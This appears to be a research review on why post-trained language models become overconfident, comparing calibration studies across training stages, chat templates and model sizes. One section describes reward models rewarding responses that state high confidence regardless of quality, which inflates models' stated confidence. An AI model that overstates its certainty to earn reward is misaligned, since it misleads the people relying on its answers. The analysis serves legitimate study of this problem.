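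This implies that step-by-step reasoning may break the calibration, because a model can plausibly anticipate its answer to a short factual question but not the result of a long calculation it has yet to carry out. The theory's other limits still apply, so calibration may also fail after training on rewards or preferences, and on questions unlike the pretraining text, such as those in TruthfulQA.

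The researchers tested the idea about anticipation directly. They trained small add-ons for five Qwen 2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of final answers each model would produce on GSM8K. Where the add-on predicted poorly, the model also tended to be poorly calibrated. Most of these cases involved step-by-step reasoning. This fits the theory, but the evidence covers only 15 combinations of model and response style on one benchmark.

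Over 650 further experiments covered models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Many of the tuned models were not, and most of those were overconfident. Grouping by meaning does not correct the overconfidence of tuned models. When a response is only a word or two long, the share of samples that agree is little more than an estimate of the token probability, so it is concentrated in the same way.

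With step-by-step reasoning, base models became underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. Tuned models were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on a harder set of mostly competition-style problems.

### Four methods on long answers

Müller and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about tuned models. Their second experiment used 250 questions from each dataset and drew ten responses to each prompt. The questions included arithmetic problems and multiple-choice questions in science and other subjects. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA. They computed four confidence scores from the same responses, so differences between the scores could not come from differences in the text.

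Stated confidence and P(True) were two of the four, and both clustered at high values, as described above. The third, claim-conditioned probability, uses another model to classify which likely alternatives to each token would preserve the meaning and which would contradict it. It turns this into a score for each token and multiplies the scores. For long responses, the product is nearly always close to zero. For example, a thousand tokens scoring 0.99 each give 0.00004. A single misclassified alternative can also ruin the score for the whole response.

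Only the fourth method, answer consistency, was well calibrated. It scores each response as the share of the ten samples that reach the same conclusion, and its calibration plots were close to the diagonal across models and datasets.

The reasoning that precedes an answer may explain the difference. If $r$ stands for a chain of reasoning, the probability of a final answer $a$ is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

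Suppose seven of ten chains lead to B and three to C, and each response gives its own final letter a probability of 0.99. Each response then looks nearly certain, while answer consistency gives B a score of 0.7, because the uncertainty lies in which chain the model writes. Müller and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, though their experiment did not test it.

This is a problem for the strict version of Wagner and Abend's argument. They class grouping by meaning with token probabilities because it still measures what a model produces, and the same is true of answer consistency. A model that always gave its best answer would reach the same conclusion in every sample and score 1.0 on every question. The scores varied with correctness, so real tuned models evidently do not always give their best answer, at least when they reason at length.

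### Whether the two studies conflict

Müller and colleagues present their result as an extension of *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, which they describe as limited to short, single-step answers. But that paper also tested step-by-step mathematics and found that tuned models were miscalibrated on it. Both studies used GSM8K, so the choice of task cannot fully explain why their results differ.

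One difference is that *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* scores each question once, by its most common answer, while Müller and colleagues score every response. Suppose six of ten responses to a problem give the right answer and the other four give four different wrong ones. Scoring by question gives one right answer with confidence 0.6, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.40. Scoring by response gives six right answers at 0.6 and four wrong ones at 0.1, so the average gap is 0.28 and the same samples look better calibrated.

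The prompts also differ. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues asked the model separately whether each option was correct. Three of the four options are wrong, so a model that rejected every option would be right on 75% of these judgements. Agreement is also easier to reach on whether an option is wrong than on the answer to an open question.

Their summary statistic is the correlation between each bin's confidence and its accuracy, with every non-empty bin weighted equally. It can be high for reasons that have little to do with calibration. If the majority of ten samples on a set of yes-or-no judgements is right 80% of the time, no matter how large the majority is, the degree of agreement carries no information about whether the majority is right. Responses with scores from 0.6 to 1.0 are right 80% of the time, those with scores from 0.1 to 0.4 are right 20% of the time because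 they disagree with the majority, and ties are right half the time. The correlation across these ten bins is 0.90, and it would be the same if the majority were right only 60% of the time. Strong correlations for answer consistency are therefore weak evidence, and the case for calibration depends on the plots.

Differences between the models may also explain some of the disagreement. Ten of Müller and colleagues' 12 models had at least 20 billion parameters, while the other study included many much smaller ones. A strong model gets nearly every GSM8K problem right in nearly every sample, so its calibration error can't be large under either method.

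These differences could explain most of the conflict on GSM8K. They are a less convincing explanation for hard problems, where one study found overconfidence in tuned models and the other found good calibration, though the two used different questions. Scoring one set of responses both ways would show how much of that disagreement is real.

### When a model repeats the same error

Agreement among samples is evidence of correctness only if wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If a model has learned a false fact, or always misapplies the same formula, its samples will agree on the wrong answer. Müller and colleagues acknowledge this and report that such errors did not dominate on the tests they used.

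Low consistency can also be misleading, because a question with two reasonable interpretations will divide the samples even if each answer is right for its own interpretation. Measuring consistency also requires a program or another model to decide which responses agree. This is fairly reliable for multiple choice, where three different judging models gave the same verdict on 97.7% of 10,000 responses, but it is harder for open-ended answers.

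Repeated errors are the most serious of these problems, because they get the highest possible score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each sampled ten times. It gives the same correct answer every time on 70, the same wrong answer every time on 20, and varying answers on the other 10. Answer consistency gives a score of 1.0 to the first 90, of which only 78% are right, and an operator who checks only the inconsistent answers will miss all 20 repeated errors. Drawing 50 samples per question would not reveal them, since all 50 would contain the same mistake.

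## What causes the narrowing: training stage, chat format or opening words

Post-training alters the model's parameters in stages, puts conversations into a chat template, and gives replies stock openings such as "Sure". Any of these could narrow the distribution. The evidence is strongest for the parameters, because tuned models stay overconfident on multiple-choice questions even without the template, and a one-letter answer has no opening words. Experiments show that the template and the opening words also have their own effects. Reward models give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, but the experiments that found this did not measure token probabilities. The idea that tuned models treat their own text as expert testimony is still a conjecture.

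### Removing the chat template

Earlier studies tested tuned models inside the chat template, so they could not separate the template's effect from the effect of training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore compared the base model with a plain document, the tuned model with the same document, and the tuned model with its chat template. They used a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

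The first column of figures below gives the average ECE on MMLU when the probabilities of the answer letters are used as confidence. For the other columns, the researchers showed the model each of the four options in turn and had it rate its confidence in that option with a true-or-false judgement (P(True)), a percentage, or one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

| Condition | Letter probabilities | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
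|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain document | 0.062 | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned, plain document | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.548 | 0.453 |
| Tuned, chat template | 0.220 | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |

For letter probabilities, tuning added 13.1 points of calibration error and the chat template added another 2.7, so tuning accounts for about five-sixths of the increase. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with tuning and 1.1 with the template. The template worsened the calibration of letter probabilities in all six models, but slightly improved the calibration of P(True) in three.

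Tuning raised the error for all three kinds of reply, so asking for confidence in words did not prevent the increase, although the base models' stated confidence was already poorly calibrated. The columns are also hard to compare because the four letter probabilities have to sum to 1 and the four separate judgements do not. With the template, the average total over the four options was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. Even 198% means an average confidence of about 50% in options that are right 25% of the time, which implies an ECE of at least 0.245.

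The experiment has no fourth condition in which base models receive the template, so it measures the template's effect only on models trained to use it. The two prompts also differ in wording. The plain document contains the phrase "a multiple-choice question (with answer)", while the chat version includes an instruction to answer the question, so some of the 2.7 points may come from that instruction.

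The template matters more on questions that models answer in their own words. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar three-way comparison on 22,267 factual questions of this kind. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95.

| Model | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
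|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the parameters account for most of the increase. Their counts support this only for Mistral, where 51% of the increase is present without the template, compared with 34% for Qwen3 and 15% for Llama 3. The template has less effect on MMLU, probably because the multiple-choice prompt already restricts the reply to a letter after "Answer:". On an open question, the template can also affect how the model words its answer. The exact shares deserve little weight, because the paper elsewhere gives different counts for some of the same models, and tuning lowers accuracy in one set of its results and raises it in another.

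### The same answer in the assistant's turn and the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that the template makes models overconfident by marking an answer as their own. To test this, they placed each answer in the assistant's turn and then had the user ask how confident the model was in it. They also placed the same answer in the user's turn, together with the question and the request for a confidence level.

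Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn than when it was in the user's, by 15.8 points for P(True), 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for phrases. Some wrong answers received near-zero confidence in the user's turn but up to 60% in the assistant's. The gap also appeared on school mathematics, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without options, where it averaged between 7.5 and 19.6 points. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the gap was 7.6 points for P(True), 11.2 for percentages and 22.2 for phrases. A model that simply deferred to the user would have been more confident in answers from the user's turn.

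The experiment shows that the framing changes confidence, because the answer was the same in both versions, but it doesn't isolate ownership as completely as the paper suggests. When asking for a percentage or a phrase, the researchers wrote "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so the wording of the question may contribute to the gap. The model also had not chosen most of these answers, since the researchers put all four options into the assistant's turn, one after another, and at most one can have been its preferred answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model is confident in an answer because it would not have produced it otherwise. If so, the model is inferring this from the position of the text, since it did not produce the answer.

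Ownership cannot explain the narrowing of the letter probabilities. When the researchers read those probabilities, the assistant's turn contains only "Answer:", so the model has no earlier answer to favour. Ownership matters for methods that ask a model to assess an answer already in the conversation. In those methods, the answer is better placed in the user's turn than in the assistant's.

### Which stage of training narrows most

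Researchers can use intermediate checkpoints to attribute the narrowing to particular stages of post-training. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens, on a story-writing task. In OLMo 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13B version, DPO reduced it more (25.6%) than supervised fine-tuning did (14.9%).

They also examined a separate set of public checkpoints, in which supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35 and DPO lowered it further to 2.17. Applying proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm most associated with RLHF, to the fine-tuned model also gave 2.17. Because the branching factor is an exponential of entropy, the drops are most fairly compared on a log scale, where supervised fine-tuning accounts for 87% of the total. An iterative form of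 DPO, which keeps collecting preferences on the model's latest responses, narrowed the distribution less than ordinary DPO.

Therefore, no stage is always the main cause. The story task had only 11 prompts, so a difference such as 14.9% versus 25.6% could be partly due to the choice of prompts.

A model's distribution of stories can narrow without its calibration getting worse, and the stage that narrows the distribution most may not be the one that causes the most overconfidence. Huang and colleagues provide some evidence on both points by testing each stage of Tülu 3, a fully documented post-training of Llama 3.1 8B that ends with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. The answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so their probabilities are comparable. The table shows the effective number of choices for the first token, calculated from its reported entropy, and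 how many answers, right and wrong combined, reached a confidence of 0.95.

| Stage | Effective choices for the first token | Answers with confidence of at least 0.95 | Share of those that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 38 | 6.8% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17 | 14.4% | 8% |
| DPO | 9 | 24.1% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 | 28.5% | 13% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that the number of confident errors rose almost 14-fold, from 63 to 852. About a factor of four comes from the tuned model being confident more often, including when it is right. The rest comes from its confident answers being less reliable. A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of its confident answers, and only the base model meets that standard. Each training stage makes these answers less reliable, with the largest drops at supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

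Their other series of checkpoints, based on Mistral 7B, shows that answer length can easily distort such counts. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, even though the effective number of first tokens dropped from 23 to 7. The fine-tuned model had started to answer in full sentences, which contain ordinary words such as "the" or "official". These words have many alternatives, so they lowered the average probability below 0.95 even where the model was nearly certain of the name or date.

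### Why preference optimisation keeps widening the gaps

For a preferred response and a rejected one, let $\Delta$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the first against the second, compared with the reference model. The DPO loss on that pair and its derivative are

$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \frac{dL}{d\Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $\beta$ is a constant. The derivative is negative at every finite $\Delta$, so a larger gap always lowers the loss. With $\beta = 0.1$, the pressure at $\Delta = 40$ is down to about 4% of its initial strength, but it never reaches zero. Huang and colleagues argue that this pushes models towards certainty even about facts they do not know.

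Their argument assumes that all labels on a pair agree. If 60% of annotators preferred the first response and the training data included all their votes, the loss would be lowest where $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = 0.6$, or $\Delta \approx 4$. With a single vote per pair, as is common, only the limits of the network and the end of training keep $\Delta$ from growing further.

Huang and colleagues tested the mechanism by training Mistral 7B with DPO for ten passes through the data. Confident errors increased from 1,630 after one pass to 2,409 after eight. When they capped the gap that DPO rewards, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes. Uncapped growth in the gap therefore causes overconfidence in prolonged training. After one pass, the cap prevented only 39 of the 1,630 errors, so this growth explains little of the overconfidence after a short run of DPO. Even with the cap, calibration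 error rose from 0.279 after the first pass to 0.332 after the eighth.

### Training method or training data

Comparing training stages mixes the effect of the training method with the effect of the data, because developers use different data at each stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, which has several versions built from one 7B base model. The Think version learned from step-by-step reasoning written by two other models. The Instruct version learned from more varied examples without the reasoning. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning.

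| Version | Change at supervised fine-tuning | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's diversity. Think and Instruct finished with similar diversity but lost it at different stages, so the effect of a training method depends on the data and on how much diversity earlier stages have left. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity. This is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning can widen a distribution as well as narrow it, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because retraining a model that has already narrowed may differ from training a base model.

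The researchers also checked whether the reasoning format was responsible for the loss of diversity. They made the Think models skip their reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on a set of geometry problems, but the answers were hardly more diverse. Yang and colleagues reached a compatible result for Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. These models had a lower branching factor than ordinary tuned models even at the same position in the response, so the length of their reasoning could not explain the difference.

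The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with the theory that rewards concentrate probability. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model preserved 93% of its diversity, even without a penalty for moving away from that model. One explanation is that each of these models trained on a limited set of tasks, and much of the 15-task average comes from tasks that the reward did not cover. The training also seems to have changed the models only modestly. They solved 49% to 61% of GSM8K problems with a single answer, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The result shows that some reinforcement learning causes little narrowing, but longer or broader training might cause more.

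Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but it causes overconfidence partly because each training example assigns all the probability to one next token. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) compares this standard target with label smoothing, which moves a small share of the target probability to the other tokens. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the Alpaca instruction dataset raised its ECE from 0.253 to 0.476 with the standard target, but lowered it to 0.151 with 10% smoothing. In each of eight combinations of model and dataset, standard fine-tuning increased ECE, and 10% smoothing gave a lower ECE than the standard target. The models answered only 11% to 17% of the questions correctly, so the finding mainly concerns confidence on questions they cannot answer.

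With suitable data, supervised fine-tuning can improve calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained copies of the tuned Qwen3 4B on the same data with three methods. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the average ECE over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034. DPO made the confidence scores less reliable, as did GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several sampled responses to the same prompt.

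This is the most direct comparison of the methods because they used the same data. But it favoured supervised fine-tuning, because the data covered the same seven tasks as the test and included judgements of whether answers were right, so the model could learn how often to say "yes". Ordinary instruction data contain confident answers and rarely show how often such answers are wrong, so training a model to match them does little to encourage it to express doubt.

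### Opening words

Yang and colleagues propose that tuning may steer the model towards openings that already have predictable continuations, while creating little new behaviour. A base model has fewer plausible next words after "Sure, here are three tips" than before the reply began. If tuning mostly makes such openings more likely, a base model's next-word probabilities should also become more concentrated when the model is given one.

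The researchers tested this with a method called nudging, in which the base version of Llama 3 70B wrote most of each response. Whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied one word before the base model continued. Most of these interventions came near the beginning, and the base model's branching factor fell quickly. On MMLU it also fell, but more slowly. The base model's parameters never changed, so the experiment shows that a few words in the context are enough to narrow a base model's later choices.

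The procedure inserts the tuned model's words where the base model is most uncertain, and settling any uncertain choice could make the following text more predictable. The result therefore does not show that tuned models are narrow because of their opening words. A useful control would take the inserted words from a small base model. If those narrowed the distribution just as much, the style of the tuned model's words would not matter. The tuned model's preference for openings such as "Sure" also needs an explanation, since something in training must have made them so likely.

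Opening words may explain much of the narrowing later in a long response, but they cannot explain the following results, including those from tasks with very short answers. When Ansari asked for a random number, the reply already began with "Answer: " and the tuned models still concentrated on a few numbers. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' study, the tuned models were overconfident in a single letter that followed the same word. Jang and colleagues also found narrowing when they kept the prompt fixed and changed only the parameters.

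### Rewards for stating high confidence

In RLHF, any bias in the reward model can spread to the language model. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models prefer responses that claim to be confident. They used a benchmark of nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the responses, choosing a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low.

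In one test, the better response got the low number and the worse response the high one. In two others, the reward model compared responses that were identical except for the number. The percentages below come from the paper's counts. The third row shows the second model after a correction described below.

| Model that assigns the rewards | Prefers the better response, no numbers | Prefers the worse response when it has the high number | Prefers the high number on identical better responses | Prefers the high number on identical worse responses |
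|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM Llama 3 8B | 92% | 59% | 97% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 83% | 52% | 97% | 94% |
| The same model, corrected | 82% | 31% | 64% | 38% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 75% | 36% | 60% | 59% |

ArmoRM normally scores the better response higher 92% of the time, but a random number was enough to make it score the worse one higher in most pairs. In the comparison of identical responses, only the number differed, so the number itself raises the reward. The bias is much weaker in Tülu 2, a DPO model whose probabilities serve as an implicit reward.

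Leng and colleagues then modified PPO in two ways. PPO-M corrects the reward model before reinforcement learning begins. It gives the reward model further training in which a good response should score higher with a high number, and a bad response should score higher with a low one. With $y_c$ for the chosen response, $y_r$ for the rejected one, and $h$ and $l$ for the high and low numbers, the loss for each prompt is

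$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\bigr)$$

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement, obtains a reward $\hat r$ for the rest of the response, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards. The final reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1. A response that earns 2 ends with 2.8 if it states 90% confidence and 1.4 if it states 20%. A response that earns 0 ends with −0.8 at 90% and 0.6 at 20%. High confidence therefore pays only when the response is better than average. Neither method needs to know which answers are correct, because both use preference for a response as a substitute for correctness.

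The researchers tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes 24 comparisons. PPO-M had a lower calibration error than ordinary PPO in 23 of them, and PPO-C did in all 24, usually with similar accuracy. AUROC remained between 0.49 and 0.70 for both methods. Both mainly lowered the models' stated confidence to a more realistic level.

In the same results, ordinary PPO had a lower ECE than the supervised fine-tuned model in 13 of the 24 cases, which does not support the paper's statement that ordinary PPO worsens calibration. One reason is that PPO often improved accuracy, which reduces overconfidence if the stated confidence stays the same. A more relevant comparison is with a version of PPO in which some training prompts asked for a confidence level but the reward model was uncorrected. For Llama 3 8B, this version had a higher ECE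 than ordinary PPO in 9 of 12 cases. Without step-by-step reasoning, its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six datasets, so its stated confidence was almost useless for distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. The effect was less consistent in Mistral 7B.

This is good evidence that a biased reward can inflate stated confidence when the training prompts ask the model to state it, but much weaker evidence about token probabilities. Rewarding "Confidence: 9" makes that text more likely, but does not by itself raise the probability of answer A over answer B. Rewarding the best answer would concentrate the answers, as in the earlier calculation with rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, even if the reward model did not score confident wording higher.

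### Treating its own text as a reliable source

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in the post *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*. During pretraining, every text comes from outside the model and may contain facts the model lacks. If a physics professor writes that a certain numerical method is the state of the art, a model that has not encountered the method before will predict the rest of the document better by treating the claim as true. Pretraining therefore rewards the model for learning from the text in its context.

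When the model generates text, its own guesses take the place of the professor's claims. These guesses add no new information about the world, but the model has learned to treat earlier text as evidence. In nostalgebraist's view, instruction tuning makes this worse because it steers the model towards text that an ideal expert would write. After stating a wrong date, the model continues as if such an expert had written it, and an expert who knew the date would have no reason to retract it.

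The post adds that training a model to admit ignorance is harder than training it to answer. An annotator who writes a correct answer only needs to know the facts, while one who writes "I don't know" at the right moments also needs to know which facts the model lacks. Demonstrations that are always correct teach the model to sound as sure when it is guessing as when it has the facts.

The post reports no experiment, but some later findings fit its explanation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found higher confidence for answers in the assistant's turn, as one would expect if the model treated that turn as an expert's words. Yang and colleagues gave models a partial plan followed by a message about its progress. The branching factor rose more when the message invalidated part of the plan than when it reported that all was well, and the effect was smaller in heavily tuned models. The smaller effect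 could mean that these models tend to stick to their own text, although they have a low branching factor in any case. Models also narrow as they continue random tokens, which contain no claims to treat as true, so some of this narrowing must have another cause.

The hypothesis cannot explain overconfidence in the first token of an answer, because the model has not yet written any text to rely on. It can be tested on later text. If tuning makes a model rely more on text in its own turn, the gap between the assistant's and the user's turns should grow from one post-training checkpoint to the next, even when both prompts ask about "the answer". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the two turns only in finished tuned models.

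## How the pattern differs between model families and sizes

Each developer post-trains its models on its own data and with its own mix of methods, so tuning may not harm calibration equally across model families. Most tuned models have a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than their base models, by anywhere from half a percentage point to more than 60 points. Larger tuned models usually have a lower ECE than smaller ones, mainly because they get more answers right. Their average confidence seems to be as high or higher, and they give at least some of their wrong answers a higher probability than a smaller model would.

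### Calibration error by family and size

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) measured seven pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question instead of four. The last column of the table, calculated here, is the highest average confidence each tuned model could have had.

| Model | Accuracy, base | ECE, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, tuned | Confidence ceiling, tuned |
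|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.7% | 0.06 | 28.1% | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 32.1% | 0.04 | 32.8% | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.6% | 0.06 | 43.1% | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.2% | 0.07 | 14.2% | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% | 0.02 | 29.8% | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% | 0.02 | 39.8% | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 0.04 | 47.8% | 0.48 | 0.96 |

Accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points in any pair, while ECE rose by 0.27 to 0.62. In an extreme case, the tuned Gemma 3 1B got 14% of the questions right, when guessing would get about 10%, and had an ECE of 0.66.

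Hu and colleagues do not state their formula, but they must have scored only the top answer, because every tuned model in the table has an ECE well above 0.2. If they had scored all ten options, the ECE could not be higher than that. The worst a model can do on one question is to put all its probability on a wrong option, which leaves a gap of 1 for that option and a gap of 1 for the right one, or an average of 0.2 over the ten options.

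Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report separate results for the six models in their study of the chat template. The table shows each model's ECE on MMLU, with the template for the tuned models and without it for the base models.

| Model | Accuracy, base | ECE, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, tuned | Confidence ceiling, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.066 | 69.1% | 0.167 | 0.86 |
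| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 0.057 | 79.3% | 0.109 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 0.043 | 73.0% | 0.242 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 0.040 | 83.2% | 0.137 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 0.062 | 58.1% | 0.421 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 0.103 | 74.5% | 0.245 | 0.99 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe these scores as covering all four options, but the numbers are consistent only with scoring the chosen answer. Tuned Gemma 3 4B has a Brier score of 0.416 at 58% accuracy. If the score were averaged over all four options, each wrong answer would score at most 0.5 and each right answer at most 0.19, so the model's overall score could not exceed about 0.32. The figures in both tables therefore appear to use the same kind of ECE, although the tests and prompts differ.

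ECE rose after tuning in all six pairs, but in each family the larger model had a smaller increase and ended with a lower ECE. The accuracy figures suggest an explanation other than larger models being less prone to overconfidence.

### Why ECE misleads about size

Average confidence minus accuracy is the weighted sum of the gaps in all the bins, with underconfident bins counting as negative. ECE adds up the same gaps but counts all of them as positive, so it is at least as large:

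$$\overline{\mathrm{conf}} - \mathrm{acc} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr) \le \mathrm{ECE}$$

Average confidence can be no higher than accuracy plus expected calibration error (ECE). It equals that sum if no bin is underconfident and is lower otherwise. The tuned Gemma 3 models seem to be close to this limit. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, accuracy plus ECE is 0.93 for the 4B and 12B models and 0.95 for the 27B model. Hu and colleagues plotted these models' average confidence on GPQA, which was over 0.9, compared with about 0.4 before tuning.

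For tuned Qwen 2.5 on MMLU-Pro, confidence may have kept rising with model size, even though ECE rose from 0.33 at 1.5B to 0.47 at 3B and then fell slightly to 0.45 at 7B. The confidence ceilings for the three sizes are 0.61, 0.80 and 0.88. The 7B model was right about ten percentage points more often than the 3B model. If both had been equally confident, and overconfident at every confidence level, the 7B model's ECE would have been about 0.10 lower, but it was only 0.02 lower.

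GPQA shows the trend more clearly because accuracy hardly varies with size. The three tuned Qwen 2.5 models answered 26% to 30% of its questions correctly, and guessing would get 25%. Their ECE was 0.24 at 1.5B, 0.35 at 3B and 0.48 at 7B. Most of this increase must therefore come from higher confidence. The base models show no such trend, with ECEs of 0.11, 0.18 and 0.13.

On Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 multi-step reasoning tasks, the tuned 7B model appears better calibrated than the 3B model, with an ECE of 0.38 against 0.46. But it is also more accurate (54% against 47%), and both models have the same confidence ceiling of 0.92.

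Higher accuracy also explains most of the apparent calibration advantage of larger models on MMLU. From tuned Qwen3 4B to 30B, accuracy rises by 10.2 points and ECE falls by 10.4, as it would if average confidence stayed about the same. For Gemma 3, accuracy rises by 16.4 points and ECE falls by 17.6. For Llama 3.1, accuracy rises by 10.2 points but ECE falls by only 5.8, which suggests that the 70B model is more confident than the 8B model.

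In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with other confidence scores. They used stated confidence, P(True) and answer consistency to compare small and large versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss, as well as models with different reasoning settings. Across 40 combinations of a model pair and a test, the larger one model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other's (correlation −0.67).

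They propose several ways to control for accuracy, such as comparing two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, or reweighting the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and the other 50%, and both always give a confidence of 0.95. Their ECEs are 0.15 and 0.45, although they express confidence in the same way. If each right answer from the more accurate model counts as $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ answers and each wrong one as $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$, its weighted accuracy is 50% and its ECE is also 0.45. With controls like these, the model that had looked better calibrated often turned out to be worse calibrated.

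However, reweighting can make a well-calibrated model look bad. A model that always gives 0.80 and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero, but reweighting it to 50% accuracy would raise its ECE to 0.30. The reweighted figures help show whether one model is more confident than another when it is wrong. Checking whether a model's 0.80 means it is right 80% of the time still requires the ordinary ECE, measured on similar questions.

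### Confidence in wrong answers

If a tuned model's confidence stays near its maximum while its accuracy improves, it must also be highly confident in its remaining errors. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (*Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, 2026) examined how much probability Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters assign to wrong answers. They asked each model 3,000 short factual questions without answer options and looked at the first token of each reply.

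Since the right answer can have several spellings, its probability may be divided among several first tokens. Yeom and colleagues therefore took every spelling that the dataset accepts as correct, collected the first tokens of those spellings into a set $S$, and added up their probabilities:

$$P_{\text{mass}} = \sum_{v \in S} P(v \mid x)$$

In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model assigns a probability of 0.244 to "Saint", 0.115 to "St" and 0.131 to "C", and the first tokens accepted for this answer have a total probability of about 0.50. But the most probable token is "Mos", at 0.312, which begins a different answer. Software that always takes the most probable token will choose "Mos", even though the right answer has a higher total probability.

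The table covers cases like this one, where the accepted tokens together had a probability of at least 0.2 but the model's top token was not among them. It gives the average probability of that top token.

| Models | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, tuned | 0.31 (0.8B) | 0.57 (72B) |
| Qwen, base | 0.27 (0.8B) | 0.31 (72B) |
| Llama, tuned | 0.33 (1B) | 0.49 (70B) |
| Llama, base | 0.26 (1B) | 0.33 (70B) |

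The tuned models in between follow the same trend. The Qwen models average 0.36 at 2B, 0.40 at 4B and 0.44 at 9B, and the Llama models average 0.43 at 3B and 0.46 at 8B. Yeom and colleagues conclude that greater size makes models more confident in wrong answers only when it is combined with instruction tuning.

The evidence for an increase with size in tuned models is stronger than the evidence for a flat trend in base models. The rise from 0.31 to 0.44 is within Qwen3.5, but the jump to 0.57 might depend on the change of generation, because the 72B model is Qwen 2.5. The Qwen3.5 models, which go up to 9B, also ran with weights rounded to 4 bits, which can alter their probabilities. The averages for the base Qwen3.5 models between 2B and 9B cover only 9 to 34 cases per model, so the evidence for the flat trend comes mostly from Llama.

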